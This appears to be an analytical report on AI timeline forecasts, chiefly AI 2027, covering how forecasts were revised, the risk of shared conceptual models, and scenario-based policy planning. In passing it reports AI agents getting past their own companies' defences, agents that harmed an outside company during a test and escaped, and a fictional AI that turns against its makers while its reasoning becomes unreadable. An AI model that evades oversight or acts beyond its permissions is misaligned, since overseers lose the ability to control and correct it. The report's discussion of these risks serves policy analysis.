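In September 2026, Kokotajlo told the Senate there was a 50% chance that the whole AI research process would be automated by the end of 2028. That is harder than automating coding but still short of superintelligence. According to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, he gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence itself by 2029. The two forecasts are for different milestones, though someone who saw only the numbers might think he had changed his mind.

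That autumn, others moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Jack Clark of Anthropic had thought AI would more likely become able to improve itself without human help in 2028, but now expected this in 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He cited recent mathematical results and a test in which the best model beat human experts at designing and interpreting AI experiments. After METR published a report from inside Anthropic, the AI Futures Project revised its forecast again. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but disagreed about 2027, putting the chance of fully automated AI research that year somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people had begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

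### Grading events against the story

A dated scenario also lets people check whether events are on course before the final date arrives. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared measures such as test scores with the scenario and found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August 2026 the project put the pace at 70–90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. At that pace an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%.

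The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because for the second, Lifland and colleagues dropped some older predictions and began to grade the speedup inside companies separately from the speedup available to the public. The speedup measure also had a poor baseline. AI 2027 came out before the downlift study, and the AI Futures Project now thinks AI was helping programmers about as much in late 2025 as the scenario had assumed for early 2025.

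The story was less accurate on politics and security. Lifland and colleagues thought its early 2026 section, on the automation of coding, was nearly right. But the mid-2026 section has China merging its companies' AI research, and they saw no sign of that. They also judged OpenAI and Anthropic less secure than the story's OpenBrain, because the companies' own AI agents could get past their defences. The largest error was in how much the public would care about AI, though the authors suspect they chose a poor survey question to measure it. The errors on politics are less surprising, since the authors had researched that subject least. Officials can learn little about the parts they would have to manage from a single figure for the pace of progress.

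Critics also dispute whether the technical measures track anything useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their work. He finds that the tasks AI can handle there are much shorter than those it can handle in METR's tests, because real work is messier, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026. He had little comparable data from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who agree about future test scores can still have very different timelines, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. AI could therefore reach the test scores AI 2027 predicted without settling whether the intelligence explosion will follow.

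### Who used each change of date

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people who had hoped for a great leap. David Sacks wrote on X that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. He argued that doomers had predicted one company's model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading models were performing about equally well. Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI the same month.

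GPT-5 could not have refuted AI 2027, in which AI agents are still unreliable in 2025 and OpenBrain pulls ahead only in early 2026. METR's measurement of GPT-5 also roughly fit its existing trend. Sacks did have a point about competition, since close rivals make it less likely that one company will control the most powerful AI. His conclusion also suited the White House, which had just published the AI Action Plan, because there was less reason to restrict American companies if nobody was about to build superintelligence.

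In November Kokotajlo posted that progress was somewhat slower than in AI 2027 and that his timelines were now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus announced that the scenario had been officially postponed, which was the news that angered Krishnan. Marcus argued that the country had built its AI policy around a fantasy, and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade. But a median of around 2030 means roughly even odds of AGI by then, which is far from Marcus's view. There is also little sign that Washington built its policy on AI 2027, since the administration had chosen to remove restrictions on AI companies.

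The press took up the subject in January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new model. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Qubit's *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026) treated the delay humorously in Hungary, with a headline saying that the end of the world had to be postponed. Both it and Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, in Romania, reported that superintelligence was now forecast for 2034 and that the new forecast gave no date for human extinction.

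The AI Futures Project replied that these reports had compared the most likely year, 2027, with a new date that came from running the model with each setting at its median value. The reports had also presented Lifland's settings, which the website showed by default, as Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since April 2025. The project accepted some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed the old medians or the new most likely year. It changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

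The swing extended beyond one research group. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalled that short timelines spread through the AI world early in 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and that by the end of the year people's forecasts were longer than before those models came out. Antena 3 quoted Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, as saying that many people had moved their dates later as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were.

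Campaigners also use revisions that move the dates closer. In the autumn of 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until safety and security were much better. Zvi thought many of the people shortening their timelines should have done so months earlier, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been open about their pace. If a group had wound down its plans because of the January headlines, opinion would have turned against it nine or ten months later.

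### Does it amount to crying wolf?

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a LessWrong post from June 2025, Valentine suggested that people who expect AI to bring disaster should reconsider if the world in 2028 still feels much as it did in 2025. He guessed that they would instead say their timelines had been slightly too short and that AGI was now imminent. He thought part of their sense of doom came from their own psychology, which new evidence about AI wouldn't change.

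Kokotajlo's record gives this worry some support. In December 2022, his median forecast for AGI was about four and a half years away. In January 2026, three years later, it was nearly five years away. His April 2026 revision, however, shortened this to a little over three years.

However, even a perfect forecaster would seem to keep postponing the date. The invented forecaster near the start of this report gives AGI a median year of 2031 and a 31% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the remaining 69% is rescaled to 100%, and the median moves six years later, to about 2037, just because the early dates have passed. A later median is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting, and people can learn more from checks along the way, such as the 65% and 75% grades.

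The AI Futures Project defends revisions as normal in a young field. It cites an earlier model by Tom Davidson, in which correcting an error moved the median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Forecasters have to change their dates to correct mistakes and to account for new developments, but a reader can reasonably distinguish between these two reasons. The April 2026 revision responded mainly to new AI systems, whereas much of the 2025 correction fixed errors that had been in the code since publication.

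A warning can also be worth acting on even if it is probably false. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $20 million loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 5%. At a 10% chance, nine in ten such warnings will be false, and taking the precaution each time is still right. But people may lose patience after the first few false alarms.

Studies of weather warnings disagree about how quickly that happens. A 2009 study of American tornadoes by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29%. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned people in South Carolina after two 1996 hurricanes had missed their coast, and found that earlier unnecessary evacuations seemed to have had little effect on whether they would leave again.

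In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes gave false alarms. Telling participants the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and led to better decisions. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms had no significant effect on whether they followed it. If the same holds for AI forecasts, Lifland had less reason to fear that being open about uncertainty would make readers dismiss the forecast.

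The comparison is loose. The participants learned the next morning whether the roads had frozen, and people in tornado country hear many warnings in a lifetime. A minister may read only one AI scenario, and people may never agree on whether it was a false alarm. If a company stops employing human programmers in 2028, some will say that AI 2027 was wrong and others that it was off by a year.

A fall in the stock market could weaken confidence in forecasts of near-term AGI before their dates arrive. AI companies' share prices depend on profits, interest rates and competition as well as on what their systems can do, so prices could crash while the technology kept improving. American technology shares lost more than three-quarters of their value between 2000 and 2002, yet internet use kept growing. Officials who had heard that AGI was near would probably still take a crash as proof that it wasn't,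 and advocates who had cited the companies' fast-growing revenue as evidence for short timelines would find it hard to object.

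## What goes wrong when one conceptual model guides many decisions

A conceptual model is the set of assumptions about causes, actors and pace that underlies a scenario and the priorities people draw from it. If funders, advocates and officials all take their priorities from the same scenario, one false assumption will mislead them all in the same direction. Readers can replace a date when a forecaster corrects it, but the assumptions behind it are harder to replace because most readers have never seen them listed.

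A single story can also hide disagreement among its writers. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the group wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and accepted that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, but in January 2024 Lifland's median for AGI was eleven years later than Kokotajlo's. Someone who plans around the story is therefore using one forecaster's timing, although five people signed it.

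### Five assumptions and the policies that depend on them

AI 2027 rests on at least five assumptions that people who study AI dispute. For each assumption, the last column of the table below lists work that will suffer if everyone relies on the assumption and it turns out to be false.

| Assumption | Urgent if it holds | Neglected if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research, and progress accelerates | Reports on how companies use AI internally; limits on computing power for research | Tests of products already on sale; government expertise built up over decades |
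| A few companies stay ahead | Close supervision of those companies; protection of their models from theft | Defences for hospitals, schools and power grids against attackers using widely available AI |
| The United States and China race | Export controls; technology for checking a treaty | Scientific cooperation; wider use of AI in the ordinary economy |
| AI spreads quickly through the economy | Income support for people who lose their jobs | Training, open data and clear laws that help businesses use AI |
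| Misaligned AI is the main danger | Alignment research; tools for reading a model's internal states | Protection from surveillance, discrimination and concentrated power |

The first assumption determines how fast the scenario moves. In the race ending, nine months pass between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence. Kokotajlo and colleagues allow for bottlenecks. By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, but its algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because it lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. Some researchers expect much tighter limits. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence. If that view is right, cutting the computing power companies use for research would slow useful work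 now to delay a danger still many years away.

The second assumption can support opposite policies. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it, and by August 2027 it has 20% of the world's AI computing power, twice China's share. A reader who fears a rogue AI may be glad that the government has so few companies to watch. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the president gives OpenBrain its rivals' computing power. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, describes a similar concentration in cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the market, but he wants to let competitors in. He compares the three companies to the railways that once carried 90% of America's coal, and suggests banning the companies from favouring some customers and, if necessary, breaking them up.

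Assuming a race with China makes small leads look decisive. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology widely through their economies, which were not always those that invented it. A government that accepts his argument will worry less about being two months ahead and more about whether its factories and hospitals can use AI.

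The central danger in AI 2027 doesn't depend on fast adoption, an assumption critics often attack. The AI system Agent-4 turns against its makers inside OpenBrain, the fictional company that built it, before the public has access to it. The scenario also describes the Defense Department adopting AI slowly in 2026 because of procurement rules. Evidence that businesses adopt AI slowly therefore weakens the scenario's account of jobs much more than its account of a takeover. Sarma and colleagues note that some people are especially worried by the combination of fast progress inside laboratories and slow adoption outside, because the public would see little of what was happening.

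The evidence on adoption is also ambiguous. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a study of Danish workers found almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Electricity took decades to raise productivity, so the lack of early effects can't show whether AI will matter as much as electricity did or less.

The fear of misalignment depends partly on a technical guess. In the scenario, from March 2027, OpenBrain's models think in long strings of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that if the first AIs to automate research still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Readable reasoning is therefore worth protecting, but funders also shouldn't treat the whole chain of events as settled.

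Some policies depend on more of these assumptions than others. If each assumption has an 80% chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, all five have about a 33% chance of holding, while a policy that needs only the first has an 80% chance of being useful. Protecting models from theft makes sense to anyone who fears spies or criminals, whatever they think about superintelligence. Giving one company its rivals' computers makes sense only if progress is accelerating, a race is under way and the leading AI is dangerous enough to justify a delay.

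### When five funders rely on one model

Suppose five funders each have a 30% chance of misjudging how AI will develop. If they judge independently, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.24% (0.3^5). If they all rely on the same model, it is 30%. If they are equally likely to share a model or judge independently, it is about 15%.

| | Independent judgements | Even chance of either | One shared model |
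|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of funders who are wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance that at least one is wrong | 83% | 57% | 30% |
| Chance that all five are wrong | 0.24% | 15% | 30% |

Sharing a model doesn't make the average funder's judgement any worse, and it raises the chance that no funder is wrong. But it also means that when one funder neglects an important kind of work, the others do too. When funders judge independently, at least one almost always supports that work. That support matters because returns diminish, so the first grants in a neglected area tend to do the most good.

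A shared model also makes agreement less informative. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, and each of five analysts has a 70% chance of answering correctly. If all five independently say yes, the odds in favour rise to about 69 to 1, because each answer multiplies them by 7/3. If all five copied one source, the odds rise only to 7 to 3. An official who hears the same forecast date from five advisers needs to know where each got it.

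The AI forecasting community is small, and Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. Single teams or individuals usually build the influential models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test other assumptions. The blogger titotal showed what such checks can find when he audited the AI 2027 model, but he did it in his own time.

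The sources people cite can also overlap. 80,000 Hours based its change of strategy on Metaculus, Epoch AI and the opinions of people at leading AI companies, among other things. Forecasters on Metaculus can read Epoch's research, and Epoch studies the companies' systems. Coefficient Giving, which also plans for early AGI, is a large funder of Epoch. Biological Anchors may have influenced Kokotajlo's forecast as well as Cotra's. This overlap doesn't show that the forecasts are wrong, but it means three citations may provide much less evidence than three independent sources would.

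Sarma and colleagues may themselves overcount independent evidence. They treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, so they take the shift of all three towards earlier dates as a stronger signal. But traders in prediction markets read the models, and researchers who answer surveys read the same news as everyone else. Some of the shift must come from rapid progress in AI, which all of them can see, but it is hard to know how much comes from each group reading the others.

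The RAND review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, which drafted most of the review, are products of three such companies. Models trained on much of the same text may also share blind spots. Human researchers checked the facts, which is a reason to trust them, but such checks may be less likely to catch an argument that all three models left out. The acknowledgements thank Cotra and Kokotajlo, but also Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known critics of their outlook, so the researchers did seek some disagreement.

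People who share a mistaken view of AGI can't yet test it against events, because AGI hasn't arrived. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI in which expert forecasts looked no different from non-expert forecasts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. A forecaster who has predicted AI test scores well a year ahead may still be poor at judging an unprecedented change.

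### How a forecast can make itself come true

Sociologists and economists call the effect of a forecast on the events it predicts *reflexivity*. The usual example in technology is Moore's Law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

A chip needs new machines, materials and design software, all ready at about the same time. A supplier that finishes too early or too late ends up without customers. By the 1990s the American semiconductor industry was publishing roadmaps that used Moore's Law as a baseline, so that each company knew what the others expected to need and when. Sarma and colleagues recount that Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

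The forecast helped because the companies could act on it and gained by meeting it. But physical limits still applied. Progress slowed in the 2010s as components approached the size of a few dozen atoms, even though the industry still had a strong incentive to reach the next doubling.

A forecast about AI can make the events it predicts more or less likely. If investors believe that AGI will arrive in 2028, they may pay for the data centres that bring it closer. If AI 2027 persuaded governments to slow AI companies down, superintelligence would arrive later than predicted, and the forecast would look wrong because governments had acted on it. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is not an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and expresses the hope that the events it depicts don't happen.

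There is more evidence that forecasts can attract money than that AI 2027 has done so. Aschenbrenner published a forecast and founded an investment firm based on the same outlook, a very direct link between forecasting and investment. But large AI companies had planned enormous data centres before AI 2027 came out and could cite growing revenue. Showing that the scenario sped up those plans would require finding an investment that a company made because of it.

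### Does talk of a race feed the race?

Critics of AI 2027 worry most that its story of a race between the US and China could be self-fulfilling. In their account, the scenario convinces American officials that China is racing, so the officials speed up AI development. The Chinese government notices and does the same. Whether this happens depends on what each country thinks it would gain by racing.

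Suppose two countries each choose between caution and racing, and each gets a payoff of 10 if both are cautious and 4 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the cautious country gets nothing. A government should then be cautious only if it thinks the chance that its rival will be cautious is above two-thirds. A story that lowers an official's estimate of that chance from 75% to 60% changes the best choice from caution to racing. If the rival's government reasons the same way, both race and get 4 instead of 10.

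The story would have no such effect if racing against a cautious rival were worth 12, because racing would then be the better choice whatever an official believed about the rival. Someone who sees AI mainly as a source of military and economic advantage may value the outcomes this way, and would then already be racing.

AI 2027 gives readers reasons both to race and to be cautious. It depicts a China that never stops, which makes caution look naive. But in the race ending, the winner's AI kills nearly everyone, which makes winning much less attractive. If fear of such an AI lowers the value of racing alone from 8 to 2 and nothing else changes, caution becomes the better choice whenever the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of being cautious. The official who puts that chance at 60% should then hold back. The scenario's effect depends on which part of the story a reader believes. As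 the critics feared, Vance's answer in Rome was about China and didn't mention the danger from American AI.

The story contains some evidence that the race could be avoided. In August 2027 China fears that it is losing and has what Kokotajlo and colleagues call "a natural interest in an arms control treaty", but its overtures to American diplomats fail. Only the American government turns down a deal in this part of the story. Readers can easily miss this, since a few lines about diplomacy probably leave less of an impression than the theft of Agent-2.

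The Cold War "missile gap" partly supports the critics' case. In the late 1950s American officials forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the gap. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force later in the decade. The forecast wasn't the only cause, since the American military had wanted the missiles anyway.

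For AI 2027, the evidence covers only part of this chain. The scenario may have reinforced Washington's belief in a race, but that belief already existed, and the administration had other reasons for the AI Action Plan. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government changed its plans because of the scenario or an American decision it influenced. Race stories may well have done harm over many years, but the case that AI 2027 did is much weaker.

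People who expect dramatic change sometimes use the same language. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to sceptics, argues that because AI is unlike earlier technologies, it is "more critical than ever" that the United States and the West control its direction. A reader can therefore accept that AI is exceptionally dangerous and conclude that the United States should develop it faster.

### The model in which AI is normal

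Less than two weeks after AI 2027, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most fully developed alternative to it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. On this view, businesses need years to build products and reorganise their work around a new capability, and people stay in control throughout. In slides with the same title, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will take place "over decades".

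Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled the question. They don't think anyone can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They therefore reject the kind of arithmetic that funders use to divide budgets by timeline.

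They also expect badly behaved systems to fail early. A robot that breaks traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips as fast as possible will soon be sent back for repair, and nobody will trust it with anything important. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only partly fits this expectation. The agents misbehaved early and were found out, but they harmed an outside company during a test, before anyone had decided to trust them with real work. Gradually giving systems more responsibility can't protect people from a system that escapes during the first stage.

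The disagreement matters for policy because some measures that reduce one danger increase the other. Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Governments may need such controls if superintelligence is coming, but if AI is a normal technology, the controls leave a few companies with too much power and create single points of failure. Worms spread easily in the 2000s because so many computers ran Windows. Similarly, a flaw in one dominant AI model could affect every product built on it.

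"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm wherever it comes from. It argues that most resilience measures, including early warning systems, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government, would help whether AI remains a normal technology or becomes superintelligent. Others, such as encouraging the release of open-weight models, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends cautiously pursuing those as well, while being ready to change course. This is also a gamble, because nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

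In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers justified exceptional government powers. They argue that nuclear controls work, at great cost, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and they think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If controls provide a few months' delay, they say, governments should use it to strengthen defences at hospitals, schools and power grids.

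Their best historical example is encryption. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would use it. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. Security researchers have also long used freely available automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person can. Defenders benefited from these tools because they had better access to their own systems.

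The encryption example is convincing about criminals who use AI as a tool, but much less so about systems that act on their own, because encryption couldn't decide to attack anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, since it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. Even transparency and auditing, which both camps support, had led to no concrete federal action when they wrote. Resilience therefore shares a weakness with Plan A, since both need an unusually competent government.

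People who expect rapid change make a different objection. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this would not make AI continuous with earlier inventions, because the early stages of an intelligence explosion could look much like those of an ordinary technology. In a July 2025 reply, the AI Futures Project also argued that people were already using AI for serious professional work without waiting for the careful approval process that the normal-technology view expects.

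In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would stop being a normal technology if someone built a sufficiently strong form of AGI, that companies should be more transparent, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed about whether such an AGI was likely to come soon. A policy-maker can therefore learn more by asking what would change each side's mind than by choosing a side.

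### AlgorithmWatch on attention and money

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to the whole debate about superintelligence. AlgorithmWatch investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously, but think that stories about AGI treat its arrival as a given. As a result, they argue, governments ask how to align superintelligence when they should be asking which AI systems people want and who should be allowed to build them.

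Critics also object to the use of expected value. If a calculation includes trillions of people who might live in the future, even a 1% chance of preventing extinction outweighs anything that affects only people alive now. These critics argue that such calculations look rigorous but rest on personal guesses, and that they leave out human rights because rights are hard to express as numbers.

This is a fair criticism of some arguments for AI safety, but the case AI 2027 makes doesn't depend on concern for future generations. In its race ending, nearly everyone dies in 2030. A 1% chance of losing eight billion living people is an expected loss of 80 million, which would justify a great deal of effort even from someone who gave no weight to the distant future. The charge of treating superintelligence as inevitable also fits some AI executives better than it fits Kokotajlo and his colleagues,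 who published a plan to delay it until 2040.

Loi and colleagues suspect that forecasters favour dangers with short causal chains because these are easier to model, a concern that applies well to scenarios. They describe a longer path to disaster, in which violations of rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with a crisis when it comes. They say it would take empirical research to show whether this bias exists. AI 2027 has no research supplement on politics, which is consistent with such a bias.

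The evidence on funding is thinner. The paper says that work on extreme risks gets "outsized resources" and cites a 2023 LessWrong post for the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. The foundation has since committed more than that in one year. But the paper gives no comparable total for work on discrimination, surveillance and other present harms, including what governments spend on enforcing existing laws, so it doesn't show that the resources for extreme risks are outsized.

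Loi and colleagues describe one route into politics, a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but it doesn't show what Katz argued for or whether Heinrich would otherwise have acted differently.

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't answer the complaint about money, because they measured people's concern and not how foundations divide their budgets.

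### May a small field bet on one possibility?

People who work on AI safety have a good reply when asked to diversify their efforts. Their field is small, and the rest of the world already prepares for ordinary technological change. If there is even a 10% chance that AI will transform the world this decade and few others are working on it, a few hundred people can reasonably devote themselves to that possibility, since society's efforts as a whole are still diversified.

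The earlier allocation rule shows when this argument works. Suppose everyone else spends $1 billion a year on AI's ordinary harms and nothing on a sudden takeover. A funder thinks a takeover has a 10% chance of happening, and that work on each possibility is equally valuable if that possibility comes true. Takeover work should then ideally get 10% of all spending, including other people's.

| The funder's budget | Total spending | Ideal amount for takeover work | Where the budget should go |
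|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1.05 billion | $105 million | All to takeover work |
| $500 million | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $150 million to takeover work, $350 million to ordinary harms |

A small funder should put all its money into the neglected possibility, because even that won't reach the ideal amount. A funder large enough to reach that amount should spread the rest of its money. The figures are invented, and a funder who thinks takeover work is much more valuable would concentrate for longer. But the case for concentrating gets weaker as the field grows, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI work in 2026.

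A small chance of catastrophe is a reason to look for good interventions, but each one has to be justified separately because, as critics point out, money can also do harm. If one group of advocates persuades America to race China and another persuades it to pause, they can't both be reducing the risk. A pause could also delay medical research without making anyone safer if the paused systems would never have become dangerous.

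A foundation in a small field can leave ordinary harms to other organizations, but this justification for a narrow focus doesn't extend to governments. If a national government adopts a small field's conceptual model, nobody is left to cover the possibilities that the model leaves out.

### Two cases from climate policy

Nobody can yet say which conceptual model of AI was right, so there is no finished example in AI of a shared model that failed. Climate policy has two examples that are further along, though neither is a perfect match.

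Climate scientists use standard pathways of greenhouse gas concentrations to make their results comparable. One of them, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches by 2100. Researchers developed it around 2010 as the highest of four pathways, near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy. It was useful to scientists because large effects are easier to tell apart from natural variation. But many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", as if it described what would happen unless governments acted.

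In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to call RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway, "business as usual". The pathway would require coal use to increase about fivefold by the end of the century, but clean energy was getting cheaper and world coal use was no longer growing quickly. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 5°C under RCP8.5. They wanted researchers to call RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case and to tell policy-makers roughly how likely each pathway was.

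Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway's total, and argued that it was still the best match for planning to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain land-use emissions, and that forecasts of fossil fuel emissions were already well below the pathway. Others defend it as a stress test, because warming could be greater than expected even if emissions are lower. For example, an engineer designing a sea wall may have good reason to study an unlikely future.

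Researchers chose the original pathway for its severity, not as a forecast. The mistake was mainly in the label, because other people's reports presented it as the future to expect. Readers make a similar mistake when they take AI 2027's modal year for its writers' median. In both cases the creators had explained what they meant, but their explanation spread less widely than the headline number.

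The other case concerns an error in the data. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published an estimate in *Nature* that climate change would leave world income 19% lower by about 2049 than it would otherwise be. They based it on several decades of economic and weather data from more than 1,600 regions. That November, the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of more than 140 central banks and financial supervisors, built the estimate into its new climate scenarios, which banks and regulators use to test whether lenders could survive climate shocks.

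In August 2025 *Nature* published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. When they removed that country, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Another critic argued that the study had understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as independent. The original researchers corrected the data and changed their method, but the changes were too large for an ordinary correction, so they retracted the paper in December 2025. Their revised estimate for mid-century was 17%, and the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%.

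Sharing one estimate of climate damage saved central banks effort and let them compare their results, but it also meant that a problem with one country's records entered all of their scenarios at once. Had each bank made its own estimate, some would have been worse. It is unclear how much harm the shared problem did, because stress tests are supposed to be severe and there is no obvious public example of a bank that lent differently because of the estimate.

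The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Climate researchers had published data and code, so outsiders could find the fault in the Uzbekistan data and measure its effect. Much of AI 2027 rests on judgements, such as how a president would react, which outsiders can't check and correct in the same way. Climate researchers can also compare each pathway with the emissions that countries report every year. AI researchers have test scores, but they disagree about what the scores mean.

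Both climate examples also involve estimates that critics considered too high. A shared model of AI could just as easily underestimate the risk, as Yudkowsky believes the one behind Open Philanthropy's early grants did. There may be less time to correct a mistaken model of AI, too. Critics needed about a decade to change how people described RCP8.5, and the damage estimate was retracted about 20 months after publication. In AI 2027, going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes less than about 10 months.

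## Planning with several scenarios

Planners who can't tell which model of AI is right can look for a policy that would do acceptably well under most of them. The best-developed method for finding one is robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They designed it for decisions in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely each future is or what effect their own actions would have.

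### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

Robust decision-making starts with a proposed policy, whereas most planning starts with a prediction and works towards a policy. Planners use a computer to test the policy in many possible futures and identify what the failures have in common. They then revise the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. They consider probabilities late in the process, and only to judge whether the conditions that make the policy fail are likely enough to be worth guarding against. They don't have to estimate how likely every future is.

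Lempert and David Groves used the method with a water agency in the Inland Empire, a dry region of southern California. They ran the agency's long-term plan through hundreds of simulated futures. The plan did badly mainly when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. In the versions that did better, the agency developed local supplies early, checked its safety margin every few years, and added more supplies if the margin had shrunk.

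Nobody has a trusted simulation of AI and governments, so AI planners have to use a few written scenarios and their own judgement. Their method resembles the AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny, except that planners follow several policies through several futures. It is a weaker test than the water agency's because planners with five scenarios can easily miss the combination of events that would make their plan fail.

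### Choosing by regret

Planners can compare policies without using probabilities by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future. Under the "minimax regret" rule, they choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The losses below are invented to illustrate the rule.

| Policy | Loss if timelines are short | Loss if timelines are long | Regret if short | Regret if long | Largest regret |
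|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent restrictions | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Waiting | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Building capacity, with triggers | 45 | 10 | 25 | 10 | 25 |

Building capacity here means hiring experts, preparing tests and drafting emergency rules that take effect when a trigger occurs. Building capacity isn't the best policy in either future, but the rule selects it because its largest regret is only 25. It also has the lowest expected loss when the probability of short timelines is between about 15% and 55%, so people who disagree a great deal about dates could agree on it.

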